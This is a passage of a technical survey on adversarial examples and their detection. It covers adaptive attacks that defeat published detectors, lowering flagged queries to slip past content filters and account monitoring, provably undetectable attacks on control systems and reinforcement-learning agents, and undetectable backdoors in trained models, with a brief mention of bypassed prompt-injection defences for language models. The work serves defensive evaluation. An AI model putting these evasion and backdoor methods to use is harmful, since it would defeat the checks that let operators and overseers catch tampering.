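Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew its type and how its makers had trained it, but had no access to the trained detector. The third knew everything about it. All ten detectors failed against the third attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

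| What the detector uses | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | Digits | 98.5% detected | All attacks succeed, with changes 10% larger |
| Network that reads internal layers | Photographs | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with changes 34% larger |
| Density of clean data in a late layer | Digits | Detected | Evaded, with changes 86% larger |
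| Disagreement under dropout | Digits | 75% detected | 98% of attacks succeed, with changes 80% larger |
| Answer after blurring | Digits | 80% of attacks stopped | Evaded, with changes no larger |

"Larger" here means a higher average $L_2$ norm than that of attacks on the unprotected model. When attackers evaded the density and dropout detectors, the altered digits began to look altered to people. A detector can be useful even when an attacker can evade it, if the evasion makes the attack visible. This benefit disappeared on photographs. The dropout detector forced changes about five times as large, but Carlini and Wagner still judged the pictures indistinguishable from the originals, though they relied on example pictures instead of testing observers.

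Keeping a detector's details secret helped little. Against the detector with the extra class, an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without a detector.

Detection rates depend on the attack, even when the attacker is unaware of the detector. The network that reads internal layers detected 99% of the images made by two simple attacks. It detected 81% of those made by the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, and only by also flagging more than a quarter of clean photographs.

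A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a detector is robust. The dropout detector looked fairly robust after Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, when it still caught 60% of the attacks. They then worked out why the attempt had failed, changed the attack and succeeded 98% of the time.

One of the ten detectors worked because of a quirk in its test data, a collection of digit images whose borders are almost always black. Attacks made the borders slightly lighter, and Carlini and Wagner found that the detector was picking up this change. On photographs, which have no such borders, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

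*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined feature squeezing, which compares a model's answers before and after simplifying the input, and a group of detectors used together. Adaptive attacks defeated both with small changes to the input, and the combinations gave little more protection than their individual parts.

### Adaptive tests can also be too weak

Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, including several detectors, although most had already been tested adaptively. Many of those earlier tests had reused an attack built for another defence. No single method worked against all thirteen,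 and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack must be tailored to each defence and cannot be automated.

A claim to have tested a detector against adaptive attacks is therefore also a claim about how hard the testers tried. A detector's makers benefit when the attack fails, and a low success rate alone doesn't show whether the detector is strong or the attack is weak. One safeguard, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, is to run many attacks and count the detector as beaten on an image if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each get past a detector on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

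Defences for language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against hostile prompts, most with an attack success rate above 90%, although the majority had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found that feature-distance detectors remain vulnerable to an unusual attack that makes large, plainly visible changes to a picture without changing the model's correct answer. In a pilot study, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered pictures, while the model labelled them all correctly with nearly full confidence.

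Detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of these pictures, though anyone could see that something was wrong with them. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them at a false positive rate of 5%, but it flagged none when the attack took the detector into account. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the changes to the pictures were no smaller. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way, so an attacker needs to know only the type of detector.

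One version of the detector seemed to resist the adaptive attack only because its threshold came from the same clean images used to fit the detector. On new clean images, its false positive rate was 77%. A detector's threshold should therefore come from clean data not used to build the detector.

### The newest detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, included adaptive attacks in their detector's training. The detector, called a verifier, is a second copy of the classifier. They repeatedly generated images that fooled the classifier and were difficult for the verifier to classify, then trained the verifier to give those images their original labels. In use, the classifier chooses a label and the verifier calculates that label's probability. A low probability triggers an alarm.

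They then attacked the classifier and verifier together and kept only attacks that changed the classifier's answer to a chosen wrong label. The table shows results for small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and larger photographs (STL-10). The $L_\infty$ limit is on the 0 to 255 scale and the $L_2$ limit is on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Images | Attack limit | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
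|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ = 8 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ = 3.0 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | $L_\infty$ = 8 | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | $L_2$ = 3.0 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | $L_\infty$ = 8 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | $L_2$ = 3.0 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

The $L_\infty$ results are much better than those of older methods. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors directly, between 97% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, compared with between 51% and 57% against the verifier. One of the four, based on a Mahalanobis distance, had an AUC of 0.55% on CIFAR-10, which means that it almost always rated an attacked image as cleaner than a clean one.

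At a false positive rate of 1%, the verifier would catch about 215 of every 1,000 attacks on CIFAR-10 images and raise 10,000 false alarms for every million clean inputs.

The $L_2$ results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN show how misleading an AUC can be. The verifier's AUC was well above 50%, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it flagged less than 3% of attacked ones. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught more attacks.

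Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat these results as a sign that the verifier's robustness depends on the type of change, but part of the gap may come from the size of the limits. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour picture by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, so on CIFAR-10 and SVHN an $L_2$ limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the $L_\infty$ limit does. STL-10 pictures are 96 by 96 pixels. If the team used them at full size, the same change has an $L_2$ norm of about 5.2, so the $L_2$ limit is the tighter one. This fits the results, since STL-10 is the only collection on which the verifier did better against the $L_2$ attack.

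The adaptive training accounts for nearly all of the protection. Without it, the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The paper's other main idea, making the training attacks resemble the target class inside the classifier, improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse, raising the share of attacks that got through from 51.1% to 57.2%.

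Several other detectors from 2026 were also tested against informed attackers. *USAD* (2026), which compares the statistics of a set of inputs with those of clean ones, was tested against an attack with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, adapts a detector built for one network to another, and its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector jointly.

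In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on one attack still had a high AUC on four unfamiliar ones. This shows that it had learned more than the quirks of a single attack. However, those four attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so the paper separately tests it against attacks that were.

*Shapes are not enough* (2026) shows how good a simple trained detector can look without such a test. On particle physics data, the detector cut the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and went undetected to between 5% and 8%. The attacks came from other training runs, so nobody had tailored them to this detector. That may be a reasonable test for physicists looking for weaknesses in their own analysis, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a hostile attacker.

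### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

Detection sounds easier than correct classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector is robust to changes up to size $\epsilon$. This means that it accepts the clean input and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\epsilon$. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust to changes up to $\epsilon/2$:

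1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that input for something the detector accepts, and use that label.

To see why this works, let $x$ be the original and $\hat x$ the attacked version, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search in step 2 always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label, so the label of the input found is correct.

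The search in step 2 would take far too much computing to be practical for a neural network. The proof is mainly useful for checking published claims, because it converts a claim about detection into one about classification. Tramèr converted the claims about 14 detectors by subtracting each one's false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives the implied classifier's accuracy under attack. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any then known. For one detector of attacks on CIFAR-10, the implied accuracy was 75% under $L_2$ changes of up to 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%.

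Another defense was claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes of 8.9 on handwritten digits. The average digit is within that distance of a digit from a different class, so an attacker with this budget could replace one digit with another. The test that supported the claim can't have used the strongest possible attack.

The argument doesn't prove any of these claims false, because a detector could be as good as its makers say if unlimited computing makes robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing, and the construction needs no extra data. He also compared defences with mathematically proven robustness. The best proven classifier was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. A proven detector reached 37% under changes of up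 to 8, which is almost exactly what the theorem predicts.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes this check, partly because its reported performance is modest. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, it had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 61% of attacks, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 7%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves 27%, far below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison achieved with a limit of 4.

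The theorem applies only when changes are measured by a true distance, meaning that the distance from one input to another is never longer than the distance through a third. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, is not a true distance. The theorem also doesn't limit how well a detector can do against attackers who don't know the detector exists.

### Stealth over many queries

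An attacker who can see only a model's final answers has to experiment. Researchers have usually ranked such attacks by the total number of queries they need. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for systems that filter forbidden content. A social network hardly notices another holiday photograph, but an upload that its filter classifies as forbidden may lead it to suspend the account. They therefore separate the two costs:

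$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, and $c_0$ is the small cost of each. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of queries that the filter classifies as forbidden, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of each flagged query. A harmless picture that the filter wrongly blocks also counts as flagged.

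The team measured existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet's pictures contain no forbidden content, so the team treated each picture's original class as the forbidden one.

| Attack | Limit | Total queries (median) | Flagged queries (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $L_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | $L_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | $L_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | $L_\infty$ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

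A monitor that counts flagged queries would easily detect even RayS, the most efficient attack. If a service closed an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker would need 25 accounts to produce one adversarial example, however hard the change to the final picture was to see.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, even though this meant making more unflagged ones. Their version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original and 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. It also worked against a commercial filter for sexual content, where it made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

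For $L_2$ attacks the trade-off was much worse. A version of HopSkipJump designed to reduce flagged queries cut them by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. At the lower end of both ranges, the attacker would avoid about 320 flagged queries but send about 280,000 extra unflagged ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least roughly 900 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one, which is plausible where it leads to a ban.

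A defender who monitors only flagged queries would miss much of this traffic, but could find it easily by also monitoring query volume or near-identical queries. The relative importance of total and flagged queries differs from service to service, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both counts.

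## When is an attack statistically impossible to detect?

When a detector fails to find an attack, as Dong and colleagues' trained network did, a better one might still succeed. For some attacks, we can calculate whether any possible detector could succeed by comparing how likely each possible observation is with and without the attack.

### The best possible test

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the observer sees $x$ when there is no attack, and $Q(x)$ the probability when there is one. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

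$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Any test amounts to a list of observations that raise the alarm. Its false positive rate $F$ is the total of $P(x)$ over that list, and its true positive rate $H$ is the total of $Q(x)$. The gap $H-F$ is therefore the sum of $Q(x)-P(x)$ over the list, which is largest when the list contains exactly those observations that the attack makes more likely. Since $P$ and $Q$ each add up to 1, the increases and the decreases have the same total, and each is half the sum above. For every test,

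$$H-F\le \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

A randomized test can't do better, because its gap is an average of the gaps of ordinary tests. If the distance is 0, every test flags attacked and clean inputs equally often. The event-camera attack in the first section achieved this against one program by leaving that program's input unchanged.

With the inequality, a detector's results also give a minimum for the distance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 38.8% of one set of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, so the distance between those attacked pictures and clean ones is at least about 0.34. A detector that does no better than guessing gives a minimum of zero, which is true of any distance. For photographs, researchers can rarely get more than such a minimum, because nobody can write down $P(x)$.

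The second measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It averages, over clean observations, the logarithm of how much more likely each one is without the attack than with it. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it adds up over independent observations, which makes it convenient for long sequences. It also limits the total variation distance, through Pinsker's inequality:

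$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore keeps the gap between the two rates to at most 0.1. For low false positive rates there is a tighter limit, which Franzmeyer and colleagues take from the theory of hypothesis testing. In the notation used here, it is

$$F\ln\frac{F}{H}+(1-F)\ln\frac{1-F}{1-H}\le\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

At a false positive rate of 5% and a divergence of 0.02, no test can catch more than about 10.6% of attacks.

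This way of defining stealth comes from steganography. In 1998 Christian Cachin modelled an observer who must decide whether a file is ordinary or carries a hidden message. He measured the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence between ordinary files and files with hidden messages. Franzmeyer and colleagues credit this model as the basis of their work and use the divergence in the same direction, from clean to altered.

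### Hiding an attack among chance events

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' toy example from the first section, each round puts a system, the victim, in situation A with probability 1/3 or situation B with probability 2/3, and the victim chooses an action. Without an attack, it always chooses correctly and earns an average reward of 1. This average and those below fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action.

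An attack that always shows the wrong situation cuts the average reward to 0. But the victim now sees A in two thirds of the rounds instead of one third, and the divergence is

$$\tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{2/3}+\tfrac23\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\tfrac13\ln 2\approx0.231\text{ nats per round}$$

(Franzmeyer and colleagues' text gives about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, which doesn't match this calculation.)

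An observer learns little from a single round. The test with the largest gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate raises the alarm whenever A appears, which catches two thirds of attacks but also flags a third of clean rounds. After 100 rounds, the observer can raise the alarm if A has appeared at least 50 times, and will be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, whether or not there is an attack.

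A second attack always shows B when the situation is A, but shows A only half the time when the situation is B. The victim then sees A in $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ of the rounds, exactly as it would without an attack, so no test of these observations can beat guessing, however many rounds it covers. The attacker does less damage in exchange for perfect concealment, because the attack misleads the victim in only two thirds of the rounds and leaves it an average reward of 1/6.

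An attacker can also accept a small risk of detection. The third row below gives the result when the attack shows A in 60% of the rounds where the situation is B.

| Attack | Share of rounds showing A | TV per round | KL per round | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always swap | 66.7% | 0.333 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Swap A always, B 60% of the time | 40.0% | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.133 |
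| Swap A always, B half the time | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

An undetectable attack may still be reversible. A victim who somehow learned that the always-swap attack was running could undo it by reading every A as B and every B as A. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu (2025) points out this weakness of deterministic attacks and proposes random ones that leave the victim little or no information about the truth.

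The half-swap attack removes only some of the information about the real situation. Whenever it shows A, the situation is really B. A victim who knew this could choose B's action on seeing A and A's action on seeing B, and would earn 5/6 instead of 1/6. An attacker could remove all the information by showing A in a random third of the rounds, whatever the real situation. This would also be impossible to detect, but a victim who trusted what it saw would still earn 4/9.

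### Illusory attacks in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack *$\epsilon$-illusory* if it does as much harm as possible within a limit on detectability:

$$\text{minimise the victim's reward, subject to } \text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the victim's whole sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under the attack $\nu$. A *perfect illusory attack* has zero divergence between the two.

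They tested such attacks in four simulated tasks. CartPole and Pendulum are balancing tasks, while Hopper and HalfCheetah require a robot to move forward. The observer was an anomaly detector trained on normal runs, with its threshold set to flag about 3% of clean runs. For comparison, they ran SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits only the size of each change. SA-MDP and the $\epsilon$-illusory attack had a budget of 0.2 per step in $L_2$ norm, and the perfect attack had a budget of 1. Each cell gives the victim's average reward, followed by the share of runs flagged.

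| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | $\epsilon$-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attack relies on symmetry. It first shows the victim the mirror image of the true starting position, then what the simulator predicts from the victim's own actions. Mirrored starting positions are as common as the originals, so the sequence looks like a normal run, but the victim is responding to a simulation instead of the real system. The attack destroyed most of the victim's performance in three of the tasks, but lowered the reward by only 29% in Hopper.

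Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attackers' scores by counting no damage in any run that the detector flagged. On Pendulum, SA-MDP lowered the reward by about 1,200 points, but its adjusted damage was zero because the detector flagged every run. The $\epsilon$-illusory attack lowered the reward by about 790 points, or about 760 after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that an alarm always stops the harm, but the team acknowledges that a real system may have no safe fallback.

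The low detection rates for the $\epsilon$-illusory attacks are weaker evidence than those for the perfect ones. The team could not calculate the divergence exactly for these tasks, so they instead penalised the squared distance between what the attack showed and what the simulator predicted. They also adjusted the limit to the sensitivity of this particular detector.

The HalfCheetah result shows that attacked and clean runs differed. The detector flagged 3.1% of the 1,000 clean runs but none of the 1,000 attacked runs. It would have flagged an undetectable attack at the same rate as clean runs, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The attacked runs were apparently more regular than clean ones by this detector's measure, so a different detector might have identified them.

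Later work doesn't always keep the statistical limit. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns agents that act on images, re-implements the illusory attack with a penalty on each frame's perceptual distance from a predicted clean frame. Tests of that version don't measure whether someone could detect the attack from the whole sequence of frames.

### Ten people watching a pendulum

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested human observers. Ten graduate-level students watched a normal video of CartPole and one of Pendulum, then judged whether the system in each of 42 short clips was the same as in those videos. The $\epsilon$-illusory attack in these clips had an extra penalty on its largest change, so it differed slightly from the one used to test the automatic detector.

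| Clips | Judged "not the same system" |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| $\epsilon$-illusory attack | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP attack | 81.4% |
| MNP attack (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

Even a small study can establish a gap as large as the 49 points between the SA-MDP and illusory attacks, so people found the illusory attack much harder to notice, at least in these clips. Franzmeyer and colleagues also conclude that people were unable to notice it, because the difference between 34.2% and 32.4% was not statistically significant. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two rates are equal.

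The percentages published for each task are multiples of 1/54, which fits nine people, instead of ten, each judging six clips of each kind. Over both tasks, that makes 108 judgements for each of the two rates. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from people flagging the illusory attack 14 percentage points less often than clean clips to 11 points more often. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person judged many clips and everyone saw the same ones.

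The task was also hard. Participants rejected a third of the clean clips, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. Someone who watched the same system for an hour would have far more evidence.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a sensor gives independent readings that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds $d$ to every reading. For a single reading $x$, the logarithm of the ratio between the clean and attacked probabilities is

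$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\frac{(x-d)^2-x^2}{2}=\frac{d^2}{2}-xd$$

Clean readings average 0, so the second term disappears on average and the divergence is $d^2/2$ per reading. Over $n$ independent readings it is $nd^2/2$. To keep the total below a fixed limit $K$, the attacker needs

$$d\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}}$$

With $K=0.02$, the largest shift that can stay hidden is 0.02 for 100 readings and 0.002 for 10,000. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ because the observer can average the $n$ readings, and the random variation in an average shrinks at that rate.

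The best test of these readings has a sensitivity of $d' = d\sqrt n$, where $d'$ is the index from the section on human observers. At the limit, $d'$ is 0.2 in both cases, so an observer with a false positive rate of 5% would catch about 7.4% of attacks. If the attacker kept the shift at 0.02 for all 10,000 readings, the divergence would reach 2 nats and $d'$ would reach 2. The same observer would then catch about 64% of attacks, although no individual reading would be more suspicious than before.

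The total of all the shifts can still grow under this limit, from $100\times0.02=2$ in the shorter sequence to $10{,}000\times0.002=20$ in the longer one. An attacker whose damage depends on this total, such as someone falsifying a meter that adds up its readings, can therefore do more harm over time without becoming easier to detect.

The half-swap attack is exempt from the $1/\sqrt n$ limit because its divergence is zero in every round, so the total stays zero over any number of rounds. It changes which situation the victim sees in a given round without changing how often each one appears. The equivalent attack on the sensor reverses the sign of every reading. This turns 1.5 into −1.5, a change of 3 standard deviations, but the readings keep the same distribution because the bell curve is symmetric about zero. The limit applies only to attacks that change the distribution, not to ones like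 these that rearrange values within it.

Such attacks need natural randomness to hide in. If situation A occurred in every round, showing B even once would expose the attacker.

### Stealth in control systems

Engineers who study power grids, vehicles and other controlled machines also have several definitions of a stealthy attack. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector ever has a true positive rate above its false positive rate. In a system without noise, an undetectable attack can change the machine's internal state only in ways that affect no measurement. In a system with noise, the attack can also alter measurements slightly, because small deviations can pass as chance.

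Bai and colleagues also define a weaker form, *$\epsilon$-stealthy*. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if, for any detector that keeps its rate of missed attacks below some fixed level, the false positive rate can't fall faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ in the long run, where $k$ is the number of steps. This limits how fast evidence of the attack builds up, but not how much builds up in total. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the false positive rate could fall to about $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, after 1,000 steps, so an attack could satisfy the definition and still be easy to detect by then.

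Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, make this objection and propose a stricter definition. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than $\epsilon$, however long the attack lasts. They prove that a total divergence of at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$ guarantees this. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the limit is about 0.01 nats for the entire attack.

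An attack can continue indefinitely without exceeding such a small total if the evidence from each step shrinks fast enough. If the first step adds 0.005 nats and each later step adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 0.01 nats. Khazraei and colleagues show that something similar can happen in an unstable machine that a controller keeps steady. The attacker feeds the controller readings from a false state. The controller corrects the false state back to normal, so the readings look increasingly ordinary while the real machine drifts away. A controller that corrects errors faster can therefore make the attack harder to detect.

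Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study attackers who alter a system's commands instead of its observations. They argue that a limit on the size of the change gives no guarantee of stealth, because it ignores how the system normally behaves over time and how the victim looks for attacks. They limit the average divergence per step, $I$, which determines how quickly the victim can notice. For a detector that raises a false alarm once every $T$ steps on average, the shortest possible delay in the worst case is roughly

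$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

when $T$ is large. With one false alarm every 10,000 steps, an attack at 0.01 nats per step can go unnoticed for about 920 steps, and one at 0.001 nats for about 9,200.

| Definition | What must stay below $\epsilon$ | Evidence over a long attack |
|---|---|---|
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Divergence of one complete run | Limited in each run, but adds up over repeated runs |
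| Bai and colleagues | Rate at which false positives can fall | Can grow without limit |
| Russo and Proutiere | Average divergence per step | Can grow without limit |
| Khazraei and colleagues | Gap between true and false positive rates | Limited for the whole attack |

The same $\epsilon$ therefore means very different things in different papers. The direction of the divergence can matter too. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure it from clean to attacked, while the three control papers measure it from attacked to clean. Suppose that 1% of the time an attack produces an observation that never occurs normally, and that it otherwise leaves the distribution unchanged. The divergence from clean to attacked is only about 0.01 because the observation is rare, but the divergence from attacked to clean is infinite because a single such observation proves that there is an attack.

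### Detectable in principle but not in practice

Total variation distance takes every possible test into account, including tests that no computer could finish. Cryptographers often use a weaker standard, *computational indistinguishability*, which considers only tests that run in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply it to someone who trains a model for a client and may have hidden a backdoor in it. If $h$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, the backdoor is undetectable when every efficient test $A$ satisfies

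$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

where $A=1$ means that the test raises the alarm. The left side is again the gap between the true and false positive rates. The right side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

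A backdoor can meet this standard even if the total variation distance is close to 1. Suppose the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a secret 256-bit code. A test that tried all $2^{256}$ codes would find it, but no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any model can contain an undetectable backdoor if the client can only send it inputs and read the answers. They also prove that, for certain training methods that use random features, a backdoor can stay undetectable even when the client has the complete model and its training data. Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions that are standard but unproved. The results also cover only inspection of the model, so an observer who later sees an input that activates the backdoor has evidence that their definition of undetectability leaves out.

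*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves undetectability in the stronger, statistical sense for one class of networks. The first layer of these networks compresses $n$ input values into $m$ using fixed random weights. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This bound limits every detector, however much computing power it has. The more the first layer compresses, the smaller the bound and the harder the backdoor is to detect.

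The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. This work uses cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody without the owner's secret can find the pairs efficiently.

### What the attacker has to know, and what else the observer can see

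An attacker usually has to know what normal observations look like to imitate them. Franzmeyer and colleagues give their attacker the simulator's exact rules, and Bai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system and the statistics of its noise. Khazraei and colleagues' attacks require detailed knowledge of the machine but not of its noise.

A perfect attack can become detectable if the attacker is modestly wrong about how often each situation occurs. Suppose situation A occurs 40% of the time, but the attacker believes it occurs a third of the time and runs the half-swap attack. The victim then sees A in only 30% of rounds, and the divergence is about 0.023 nats per round. After 100 rounds, an observer who knows the true frequency and flags an attack if A has appeared 31 times or fewer would catch about 63% of attacks, with a false positive rate of about 4%. The observer also needs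 accurate knowledge, because 30 appearances in 100 rounds would seem unremarkable to someone who believed that A occurs a third of the time.

A guarantee of undetectability also covers only the variables included in the calculation. Khazraei and colleagues note that adding another variable can never lower the KL divergence. An attacker who controls a camera may therefore have to falsify other sensors' readings so that they agree with the camera's.

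In the two-situation example, the missing information is the reward, which Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the victim can't use to check for an attack. With the reward values given earlier, a victim that could see each reward would never see a zero without an attack, but would see one in two thirds of the rounds under the half-swap attack. The total variation distance per round would rise from 0 to 2/3, and the victim could detect the attack from a single zero.

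Russo and Proutiere exclude this possibility by assuming that the victim calculates its reward from the observed state and the command it intended, not the altered one. Their method can include external rewards, but these must be partly random so that natural variation can again hide the attack.

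## How is the strength of an attack controlled?

"Controllability" has no settled meaning in the literature on attacks. It can mean that the attacker chooses a strength in advance, or that the attack reliably stays within a stated limit. It can also mean that the attacker fixes features other than strength, such as the style or position of the alteration. For attacks on language models, *COLD-Attack* (Guo et al., 2024) defines it as satisfying a list of constraints.

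An attacker can limit the size of a change exactly and still need trial and error to learn how much harm it will do. The attack in *CIVA*, on agents that act on images, never changes a colour value by more than 24 on the 0 to 255 scale. *CIVA* sets the limit at 24 because larger changes looked obvious and much smaller ones barely harmed the agent.

The same attack has a separate setting for the form of the perturbation, which controls how smoothly it changes over time. In a simulated walking task, smoothing reduced the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next from 1.75 to 0.65 units per colour value. The attack remained almost as strong, with the loss of reward falling only from 26.8% to 26.1%.

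### Limits, searches and penalties

With a fixed budget, the attacker cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, so the limit holds for every input, whether or not the attack succeeds. How much damage the attack does remains uncertain.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes UnivIntruder, an attack that adds the same perturbation to every picture to make classifiers give a label of the attacker's choice. On small photographs from 100 classes, with a budget of 32 out of 255, it produced the label "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average but "road" only 40.5%. Success for "road" ranged from 14.6% on one family of networks to 93.1% on another.

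A fixed budget doesn't determine how visible an attack is either. Six attacks with the same budget in the *CIVA* walking task had SSIM scores from 0.35 to 0.75.

A smallest-change search, as in Szegedy and colleagues' original attack, reverses the problem. For a chosen wrong answer $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to } f(x+\delta)=t$$

If a search for the smallest change that flips a model's answer succeeds, the attack works on that model. The size of the change isn't known in advance, because one picture may need a tiny perturbation and another a conspicuous one. For neural networks, the search also usually can't prove that no smaller change exists. Slight compression or a different model may restore the right answer, because the altered input has only just crossed the point where the original model's answer flips.

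With a penalty, the attacker adds the two aims together:

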